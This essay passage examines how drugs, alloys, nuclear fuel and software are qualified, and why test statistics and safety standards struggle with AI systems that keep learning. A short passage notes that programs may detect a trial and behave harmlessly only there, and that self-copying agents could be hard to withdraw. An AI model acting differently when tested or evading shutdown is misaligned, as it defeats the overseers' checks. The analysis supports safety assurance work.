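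Other bodies have moved faster on general principles. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for AI-generated evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), an international guideline adopted that month on computer models in drug development also covers AI.

The FDA holds companies responsible for work they delegate to AI. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications and manufacturing procedures. Inspectors found that the company had not properly validated its process, and its representatives reportedly said they didn't know about the requirement because the AI had not flagged it.

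### Alloys and nuclear fuel

Engineers can't calculate a new alloy's strength from its composition alone, because strength also depends on how the manufacturer melts, rolls and heats the metal, and on tiny flaws that differ between pieces. For an aircraft part whose failure would destroy the structure, US rules require a design strength that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of the material exceeds.

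The simplest way to establish a strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed is to break many samples and use the weakest result. This value is too high only if every sample is stronger than the weakest 1 percent of the material. With $n$ samples the probability of that is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5 percent at $n=299$. If the measurements follow a standard statistical distribution, about 100 samples may be enough, but they have to come from many production batches. The result applies only to metal made in the same way.

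Testing time is a bigger problem for metals that work at high temperatures, because they slowly stretch under load. Alloy 617, a nickel alloy for very hot reactors, entered the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for high-temperature reactor parts in 2019, the first addition in about 30 years. Idaho National Laboratory, which led the work, says it took 12 years and $15 million. The approval covers up to 100,000 hours of use, or about 11 years. Engineers can speed up a test by raising the temperature or the load, but raising either too far may make the metal fail in a way it never would in service.

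Nuclear fuel often takes 20 years or more to qualify. Samples must spend years in a test reactor and then cool before researchers can cut them open. The US program to qualify TRISO fuel, tiny uranium grains in protective coatings, started in 2002. Its first test irradiated about 300,000 particles for three years, and no coating failed. With no failures among $n$ particles, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is one in 100,000 for this test. Researchers then heated irradiated particles in furnaces to simulate accidents, and in 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a report on the results of the program's first two tests.

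Nuclear fuel changes during use. Fission turns uranium into dozens of other elements, some of them gases, and the fuel swells. Regulators allow this because test samples have already undergone the same changes, and they limit how long the fuel may stay in the reactor to what the evidence covers. They would not approve a fuel that could turn into something untested halfway through its life.

### Crystals that nobody had checked

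Two announcements in November 2023 show what happens when proposals come much faster than checks. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of which they considered the most stable. GNoME altered known crystals, used a neural network to estimate the energy of each variant, and sent the promising ones to a slower calculation based on quantum physics. A crystal $x$ counted as stable if

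$$E(x)\le\min_{w}\sum_i w_iE_i,$$

where $E$ is energy per atom and the right-hand side is the lowest energy that any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition can reach. In other words, the crystal would gain no energy by breaking down into something else.

That calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal or what to use it for. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined a sample of the 381,000 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling something a material before anyone has shown that it does anything.

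Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the claims in the paper, and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by the paper's count). That is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but more than 99 percent of the list remains untested. Much of the dispute is about wording, because the publicity presented the crystals as discoveries when the paper had established that they passed a calculation.

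The second announcement was about making materials. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the product from its X-ray pattern and choose the next recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

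Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had made no new materials. They thought it had probably made a known compound in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. In the predicted crystals, each metal had its own fixed positions, whereas in the known versions the metals are mixed at random over the same positions. The two can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the software did not check for the disordered version.

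Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, acknowledged that a human could analyze the samples' structures better, but maintained that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. The lab did run for 17 days and make a lot of crystalline powder, which is an achievement. But the same software guided the experiments and decided whether they had succeeded, so its weakness affected both. If separate crystallographers had had to approve the results, they would probably have caught the problem before publication.

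Neither episode put anyone in danger, because a database listing does not qualify a material for use in aircraft. A crystal from GNoME's list would first have to go through years of testing, as Alloy 617 did.

### How far the analogy goes

Three features of these regimes could also apply to AI-made artifacts. The regulator approves a fixed product, and the maker must report significant changes to the recipe or the process. The number of people exposed grows in stages, so a bad product usually harms few people before someone notices. And the sponsor has to show that the product is acceptable, so the public doesn't have to prove that it's unacceptable.

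The value of staged exposure is easy to calculate. Suppose stage $k$ exposes $n_k$ people, and $m_k$ is the share of the harmful products reaching that stage that it fails to catch. If the fourth stage is general use, the average number of people exposed to a harmful product is

$$N=n_1+m_1n_2+m_1m_2n_3+m_1m_2m_3n_4.$$

If the trials expose 50, 300 and 3,000 people, general use exposes a million, and each trial misses 20 percent of harmful products, then $N$ is 8,230, compared with a million without trials. Nearly all of those exposures come from the few harmful products that pass every trial. If surveillance can stop a harmful product after 10,000 users, $N$ falls to 310.

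These numbers hold only if the product behaves in trials as it will later. Unlike a pill, a program may be able to detect that it is in a trial, as Ofria found when his self-copying programs evolved to look harmless in the test environment. For such a program, every $m_k$ is 1, so the trials catch nothing and surveillance is the only remaining safeguard.

A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, who can be warned and can consent, but an AI agent can also act on people who never agreed to take part, for example by sending them messages. A few medical products can also affect people who never took them. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from person to person and, where few people are vaccinated, occasionally regains the ability to paralyze. Countries stopped routine use of the version against type 2 polio in 2016 for this reason, but they could not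 recall the virus already circulating, and outbreaks descended from the vaccine continued for years. An AI agent that can copy itself to other computers might be just as hard to withdraw.

Trials can also test only a limited number of candidates. Roland reports that 79 new active substances reached patients worldwide in 2025. If a search produced 1,000 candidates for pulmonary fibrosis that all looked as good as rentosertib, phase 3 trials of the same size would need 320,000 patients. Rentosertib has FDA's orphan-drug designation, generally reserved for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, so the country would not have enough patients. Someone would have to choose which candidates to try, and that choice would again depend on prediction. More candidates also mean more chances for a false acceptance.

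Drug trials also provide weaker evidence of safety than flight control requires. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none suffer a given harm shows only that the harm probably affects fewer than one in 1,000. Patients may accept that risk because they are ill and the drug may help, but passengers would not accept it from a flight-control system, for which the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Staged trials therefore suit artifacts whose individual failures do limited damage, such as a program that schedules hospital appointments.

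This kind of approval also covers only those who apply, so it would not stop someone from using drug-design software to look for poisons. And it depends on the product staying the same after approval, which is why the FDA needs separate arrangements for medical devices that adapt.

### How to tell whether staged trials work

A regulator could first try staged approval for AI-made artifacts on one narrow class, such as programs that schedule hospital appointments, and publish beforehand what would count as failure. Developers should have to register every trial before it starts; otherwise they could run twenty and report only the best.

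The trials would have to predict how the program performs in ordinary use. If they find one serious error per 10,000 appointments, the later rate should be close to that. The regulator should also repeat some trials during ordinary use, with full monitoring and in conditions indistinguishable from a normal working day. A program that does worse in these than in its official trial has either adapted to the test or met conditions the test left out, and either would be evidence against the regime.

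How early the regime catches bad programs also matters. For each program it rejects or recalls, the regulator could record how many patients had already been exposed. If most bad programs are caught only after thousands of patients have used them, the early stages add delay but little safety. Recalls also need practice, so the regulator could pick an approved program at random, order every hospital to switch it off, and time how long the last copy takes to stop.

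Finally, the regime has to keep up with submissions. If the queue grows until hospitals use programs before their trials finish, the approval rate and the error rate of approved programs will be poor measures of patient safety. But a regulator can keep the queue short and the error rate at zero by rejecting everything, so the regime should also approve at least some programs that do better than the software hospitals already have.

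## Why test statistics fail for a system that keeps changing

Staged trials count failures, and the count supports a claim about future failures only if the product stays the same. Even then, testing alone can't show that the failure rate is as low as aircraft require.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on any one demand with probability $p$, and that the demands are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ demands without failing is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run of $n$ demands, the 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

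$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need 29,956 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 in total.

A system that runs continuously has a failure rate per hour rather than per demand. If that rate is $\lambda$, the system survives $T$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the bound after $T$ failure-free hours is $3/T$. Demonstrating the aircraft target of $10^{-9}$ per hour therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit.

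Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter requirement of at most a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once every 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

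Butler and Finelli also examine whether testers could establish the required reliability sooner by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend to these figures and extended it. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in $10^{15}$, which the trend reaches after 23 repairs. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

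Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider what an observer should believe after a clean test. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, her probability of seeing at least $t$ more is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, must more or less believe that it will before testing begins.

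The best-known figure for self-driving cars is 275 million miles without a death, from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard to meet. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need new ways to demonstrate safety and that regulation will have to adapt.

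Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, which cuts the requirement to about a million miles. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which he expects to keep many crashes from being fatal. This assumes that about the same share of crashes will kill someone, which is sensible for cars that drive roughly as people do. But a car that had found a new way of driving might crash less often and at higher speed.

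### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same. If a fleet of 1,000 units gets a new version every week, each version accumulates 168,000 operating hours. That supports a failure rate of about $1.8\times10^{-5}$ per hour, roughly 18,000 times the aircraft target. To reach the target within a week, the fleet would need almost 18 million units.

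The operator may want to add up a whole year instead. Suppose that 52 versions have run for $h=168{,}000$ hours each without a failure, and that version $v$ has failure rate $\lambda_v$. The chance of such a year is $e^{-h\sum_v\lambda_v}$, so the 95 percent bound is

$$\sum_{v=1}^{52}\lambda_v\le\frac{3}{h}.$$

This limits the average rate to about $3.4\times10^{-7}$ per hour. Any single version could still have a rate as high as $1.8\times10^{-5}$ per hour, because the record would fit equally well if that version were bad and the other 51 were perfect. The record doesn't limit the rate of version 53 at all, because that version isn't in the sum.

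A bad version can also complete its week without failing. A version that fails once every 100,000 hours on average has about a 19 percent chance of no failures in 168,000 hours.

Repairs are a problem too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume every repair works, although a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A weekly schedule never leaves enough time for this.

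It may not even be clear when a new version has started, because a robot can store new skills in memory without changing its model's parameters (Gao, Gautam et al., *Physical AI*, 2026). If all 1,000 units learn separately, they become 1,000 different systems, and the pooled record puts an upper bound only on their average failure rate. Each unit's own 168 hours can rule out only failure rates higher than about one every 56 hours.

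### Why seeking novelty is worse

With weekly updates, the failure rate may at least hold still for a week. If an agent learns all the time, its rate $\lambda(t)$ moves while people are trying to estimate it. A clean record over $T$ hours then supports only

$$\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\le 3,$$

which limits the average over the past but not the rate now. Butler and Finelli mention a version of this problem in a footnote about failure rates that vary during a mission. Testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each moment and test it there, for every moment of interest. They argue that if even the constant case is intractable, nobody should expect to manage the changing one. For an open-ended agent, the tests for next year's states could not even be set up now, because nobody knows what those states will be.

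An open-ended agent also goes to places that the tests did not cover. Let $m$ be the share of future demands that differ in kind from everything in the tests, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the failure probability on familiar demands, assuming these keep coming in the same proportions. An assessor who knows nothing about the new kinds has to allow that the system may fail on all of them:

$$p\le(1-m)\,p_{\text{old}}+m.$$

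A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands requires $m$ to be below 1 in 10,000, however good the record on familiar demands. A lift probably meets this condition, but an agent that seeks novelty tries to raise $m$.

For an ordinary system, testers can estimate $m$ with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ kinds of demand have each turned up exactly once in $n$ demands, the chance that the next demand is of a new kind is about $N_1/n$. With 20 such kinds in 100,000 demands, that chance is about 1 in 5,000. But the formula assumes that future demands come from the same source as past ones, so it will underestimate the chance for an agent that seeks out new kinds of demand.

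When an assessor has no fixed limit on the harm a system could do and relies on its test record instead, a certificate based on that record can hold for today's version of the system and fail for a later one. The theorem machine avoids this problem because no novelty could change the limit on its possible harm.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Aircraft do get certified, because engineers examine the design as well as test it. Suppose the examination leaves them 95 percent confident that the design has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference to combine this confidence with the test results, assuming the worst about the remaining 5 percent.

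Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would pass a test of $n$ hours. After a clean test, the probability of a further $kn$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x^{k+1}}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x}.$$

The assessor doesn't know $x$, so she uses the value that makes the result smallest. For $\theta=0.95$ and $k=10$, the result is about 96 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, would have said 9 percent. This is the tenfold gain that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which $n$ clean hours justify expecting $10n$ more. However, the assessor had 95 of the 96 points before the test started, so most of the assurance comes from examining the design.

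The gain lets a developer start with a small fleet. If the fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. A first year without failures then justifies adding more units in the second. Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a critic, rejects this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it when it also rests on justified prior confidence, but objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but reply that the estimated risk is tolerable from the beginning.

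The method still assumes that the future will be like the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers must deal with software updates separately. How much of the old evidence still applies after an update depends on what the developer can show about that update.

Test hours from before an update still count in full if the update changes nothing relevant to a hazard. Engineers may be able to show this when they change a car's map display, but it is harder to show when they retrain the network that steers, because training may alter every parameter.

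A weaker assumption is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose each weekly update has probability $c$ of making the system no worse, independently of the others. The chance that no update in a year makes it worse is then $c^{52}$, which is 59 percent for $c=0.99$ and 95 percent for $c=0.999$. So developers would need 99.9 percent confidence in each update to be 95 percent confident that the year's record still applies.

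Developers may also appeal to their methods, which have always produced good versions before. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 52 good versions, there is still a 1 in 54 chance that the next one is bad. This assumes that each version is an independent trial with the same chance of success. A version also counts as a success only if it met its target, and a week of operation can't show that if the target is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They doubt, for example, that anyone can tell how far experience with an automatic landing system applies to electronic flight controls.

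Updates can make a system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime. But those updates respond to known faults, whereas an open-ended agent also changes when nothing is wrong, and each new skill may introduce new faults.

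### Proving that an update stays safe

A proof could replace some of this guesswork. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method for retraining an agent on a new task without making it unsafe on the old one. One of the paper's tests uses Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole in the ice. The holes are in different places in the two tasks.

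SafeAdapt starts with an agent that is already safe on the old lake and a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole. From this rule, a program lists every square where at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. The agent's network gives each action a probability, and in use the agent always takes the most probable one. If $M$ is the largest number of safe actions on any listed square, the agent is certain to choose safely when the safe actions on every listed square have a total probability above

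$$\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

With three safe actions, the threshold is 75 percent. At least one safe action must then have a probability above 25 percent, and every unsafe action must have a probability below 25 percent.

The program next looks for a range around each of the network's parameters, making the ranges as large as it can while proving that the condition holds for every combination of values inside them. Together, the ranges form a box of safe networks. The program then trains the network on the new lake as usual, but after each step it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the edge. Every network produced during training is therefore safe on the old lake and doesn't need to be tested individually.

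Anisimov and colleagues compared this to ordinary retraining and to elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to important parameters but doesn't forbid them. The averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four lake were:

| Method | Dangerous squares handled safely, old lake | Attempts without a fall, old lake | Attempts that reached the goal, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
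| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the other test, agents had to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept the agent safe in every dangerous state of the old task, while the other two methods did so in 93 percent of them. It did as well on the new task as ordinary retraining. On larger lakes, it stayed perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

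The proof depends on these worlds being tiny, because the program must be able to list every dangerous state. Anisimov and colleagues therefore restrict the method to a finite number of separate states and actions. They expect the box to become too restrictive for larger networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a network that does the new task well. The safety guarantee also covers only the old lake, so an agent could satisfy it and still fall through the ice on the new one.

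The method doesn't require predicting what the agent will learn, so it is more promising for open-ended systems than any statistical method. But a four-by-four grid with four actions allows only about 4.3 billion ways to assign an action to each square, so an agent in that world must eventually run out of new behaviors. An agent that keeps finding new kinds of situations will reach some that the list of dangerous states doesn't account for, and the proof doesn't cover what it does there.

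### Confidence that moves with the evidence

The remaining reply gives up on a fixed assessment and revises confidence while the system runs. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for software that detects traffic cones in highway construction zones. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. After $r$ observations in favor and $s$ against,

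$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data may be flawed.

During operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and marks a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten clean frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines this result with the existing opinion, then moves some belief to disbelief if there were violations. Confidence therefore drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly, as it did in the simulated drives. In a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

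Herd and colleagues describe the update as deliberately non-Bayesian, since they care more about a quick response to danger than about an exact probability. The result can warn an operator, but it is not a failure rate. It also depends on knowing the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on the road. The method treats successive windows as independent, although a detector that misses a half-hidden cone in one window will probably miss it in the next. After 100 clean windows, which take less than two minutes at ten frames a second, uncertainty from the monitor alone would fall to 0.2 percent.

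Uncertainty keeps shrinking as clean windows accumulate, even if the detector has changed since most of them were recorded. Herd and colleagues suggest letting uncertainty grow again with time for indicators that people check only occasionally. For an open-ended system, it would make more sense to raise uncertainty with every change, and by more for bigger changes. But judging how big a change is brings back the problem of measuring similarity.

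### What survives when the system seeks novelty

Of these replies, proof holds up best, provided the list of hazards stays complete while the agent's behavior changes. Run-time monitoring can still prompt people to stop a system when it detects a danger that someone has already thought to measure, but it can't justify starting the system in the first place. Conservative Bayesian inference fails for the agent itself, since nobody can be 95 percent confident that skills the agent hasn't yet acquired are free of faults.

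Statistical testing may still work for a fixed part of the system, such as an independent monitor that can shut the agent down. A shutdown system acts rarely, and Butler and Finelli show that rare demands make testing much easier if each test is quick. At one simulated emergency a minute, the 29,956 tests for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about three weeks. But reliability depends on the conditions of use, and the agent helps to create those conditions. If it learns to cause a kind of emergency that the simulator left out, the test results no longer apply, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

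Developers could measure how long evidence stays valid by saving a copy of the agent every week. Using only the evidence available at week 100, they would predict how often the versions from weeks 101, 110 and 150 fail in each dangerous situation, then test those versions heavily in a simulator and compare the results with the predictions. This resembles the definition of open-endedness, but measures errors in predicting harm instead of errors in predicting artifacts. If the errors stay small as the gap grows, the agent's novelty has not affected its hazards, and the old evidence is still valid. If the errors are small after one week and large after ten, the evidence stays valid for between one and ten weeks. The simulator should include situations that the later versions discovered, because the errors will probably be largest there.

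The same bound limits even this test. If none of 59 consecutive changes more than doubles the rate of near misses, developers can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 change in 20 would do so. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would, they would need 29,956 such changes, or about 575 years of weekly updates, and each change would have to be no more unusual than the ones before it.

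## What safety standards say about software that learns

Evidence about a system goes out of date when the system changes, and most safety standards avoid this problem by basing approval on a fixed version. These standards were designed for hand-written programs. They assume that engineers settle the requirements first, that every piece of code exists to meet one of them, and that the program will behave in service as it did in testing. A trained network lacks that link between requirements and code, even if it never changes after training. If it keeps learning in service, the other two assumptions fail as well.

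### Where a trained network breaks the chain

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software since 2011, classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic failures, level D for minor ones, and level E for those that don't affect safety. For levels A to C, engineers turn the aircraft's needs into high-level requirements, turn those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement. They also write tests from the requirements and look for code that the tests never ran. Such code means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

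If a conventional program must warn the pilot about any aircraft within three kilometers, a reviewer can find the line that checks the distance. In a network trained on pictures of aircraft, thousands of numerical weights do that job together, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, identifies the low-level requirements as the point where traceability fails. Designers cannot derive them from the level above, because the trained network takes their place. Reviewers can trace the ordinary code that multiplies and adds the weights back to the network, but no further.

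Measuring test coverage to find untested code also doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety electronics in industry, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and rates techniques for each. From SIL 2 upward, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software while running. Developers can still use these techniques if they justify them to the assessor. After any change to the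 software, they must analyze the change's impact and repeat the work from the earliest stage it affects, which they couldn't do for a controller that changes every minute.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI into three classes to fit it into this system. Existing safety standards can handle the first class, the second needs additional measures, and nobody yet knows what measures would be enough for the third.

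### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

The FAA calls a system "learned AI" if its training is finished before it enters service, and "learning AI" if it continues to change in operation. The maker of a learned system may collect flight data, retrain it and issue a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. Since nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, the FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA gives this work a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected the work to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

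Learned systems are already part of aviation. According to the FAA, the newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, replaced rules designed around particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with existing regulations.

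That network was an unusually easy case. It is a level D function, for which DO-178C doesn't require a search for untested code, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. It also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers can compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output, which they couldn't do for a network that recognizes runways in fog.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much human involvement they have. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). These levels do not depend on whether a system keeps learning in use, so a level 3 drone could fly with a frozen network and a level 1 adviser could learn from every flight.

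EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2 and include supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, and unsupervised learning, which doesn't, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily allow learning in service, because engineers can train a system in a simulator and then freeze it, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo.

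EASA will at first be stricter than the scope of these drafts might suggest. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only supervised learning done offline, and no trained components at levels A or B. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection.

American and European engineers are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers supervised learning up to level C, deliberately excludes online learning, and defers reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's working group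 page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

### Road vehicles

Cars can be dangerous even when nothing in them has failed. A camera system may work as designed and still miss a white trailer against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such hazards. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behavior and try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, including those they haven't found yet. If a car's software keeps learning, a scenario that engineers tested and found safe can become unsafe without their knowledge.

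ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. It covers requirements for training data, the argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. When monitoring reveals a weakness, the maker retrains the model and evaluates it again before release. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when a subject isn't ready for a full standard.

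UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is the most permissive about learning after deployment. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a method. The maker writes a safety case, and if the product's learned behavior can change after deployment, the case must show that the changes won't compromise safety. The maker also chooses indicators that would show if part of the argument stopped being true. The standard therefore allows a car that keeps learning, but it doesn't include a way to argue that such a car is safe.

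### A change control plan for a scan reader

The FDA normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the maker sells the new version. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve certain changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency finalized guidance on how to do this for AI. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify.

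Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of adults' heads and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The company declares that it may retrain the network up to four times a year and add support for scanners from two named manufacturers. The type of network, the type of patient and the radiologist's role will stay the same.

Each update has to pass tests on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data:

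- It must find at least 916 of 1,000 bleeds, which gives 95 percent confidence that it finds more than 90 percent of them in general.
- It may raise a false alarm on no more than 12 percent of scans without bleeding.
- Its detection rate may not fall by more than 3 percentage points for any age group or type of scanner.

If an update fails, the company keeps the old version in use and records the failure. If the update passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again, and tells hospitals what changed.

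The plan doesn't cover scans of children, a search for tumors or a version that sends patients home without a radiologist's review. Each of these would need a new submission, however well the software performed. The plan should also limit how many times the company can try to pass the test. A version that really finds only 90 percent of bleeds has about a 1 in 20 chance of finding at least 916 in a fresh set of 1,000. If the company tests 12 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 45 percent.

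The FDA's guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically. Software that reads scans could therefore retrain overnight, run the tests and install the new version by morning. This is learning in service, because the device's behavior changes after deployment, but every version used on patients would have passed the tests. In the FAA's terms, the device is closer to a learned system that is updated often than to a system that changes with each scan.

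### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. An unplanned change counts if it affects compliance with the Act, as does any change to the system's intended purpose.

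The Act also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future training data. For example, a hiring program that learns only from the careers of people it recommended cannot learn which of the candidates it rejected were good.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

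Aircraft and cars mostly come under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That section contains the rule on feedback loops, but the allowance for planned changes is in Section 5. EASA must therefore address the risks of continued learning but need not offer aircraft makers the same allowance.

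The table compares the regimes.

| Regime | Is a frozen trained system allowed? | Is learning in service allowed? | What must the maker declare beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Only with additional methods agreed with the regulator | It provides no route | Requirements, software level, development and test plans |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, if the assessor accepts the justification | It advises against self-reconfiguration from SIL 2 up | Safety requirements, integrity level, techniques |
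| FAA roadmap | Yes, case by case, starting with low-risk functions | Not yet; it remains a research topic | Intended function, operating conditions, evidence of performance |
| EASA guidance | Yes, but at first not at levels A or B | Not for the first applications | Intended function, operating limits, data, human role, monitoring |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Yes, up to level C | No | Function, safety level, data and performance requirements |
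| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | They expect the maker to retrain and re-evaluate | Intended function, operating conditions, data requirements, monitoring |
| UL 4600 | Yes, with a safety case | Yes, if the safety case covers it | The safety case and the indicators that would undermine it |
| FDA | Yes | Only within an authorized plan | Planned changes, tests, benefits and risks |
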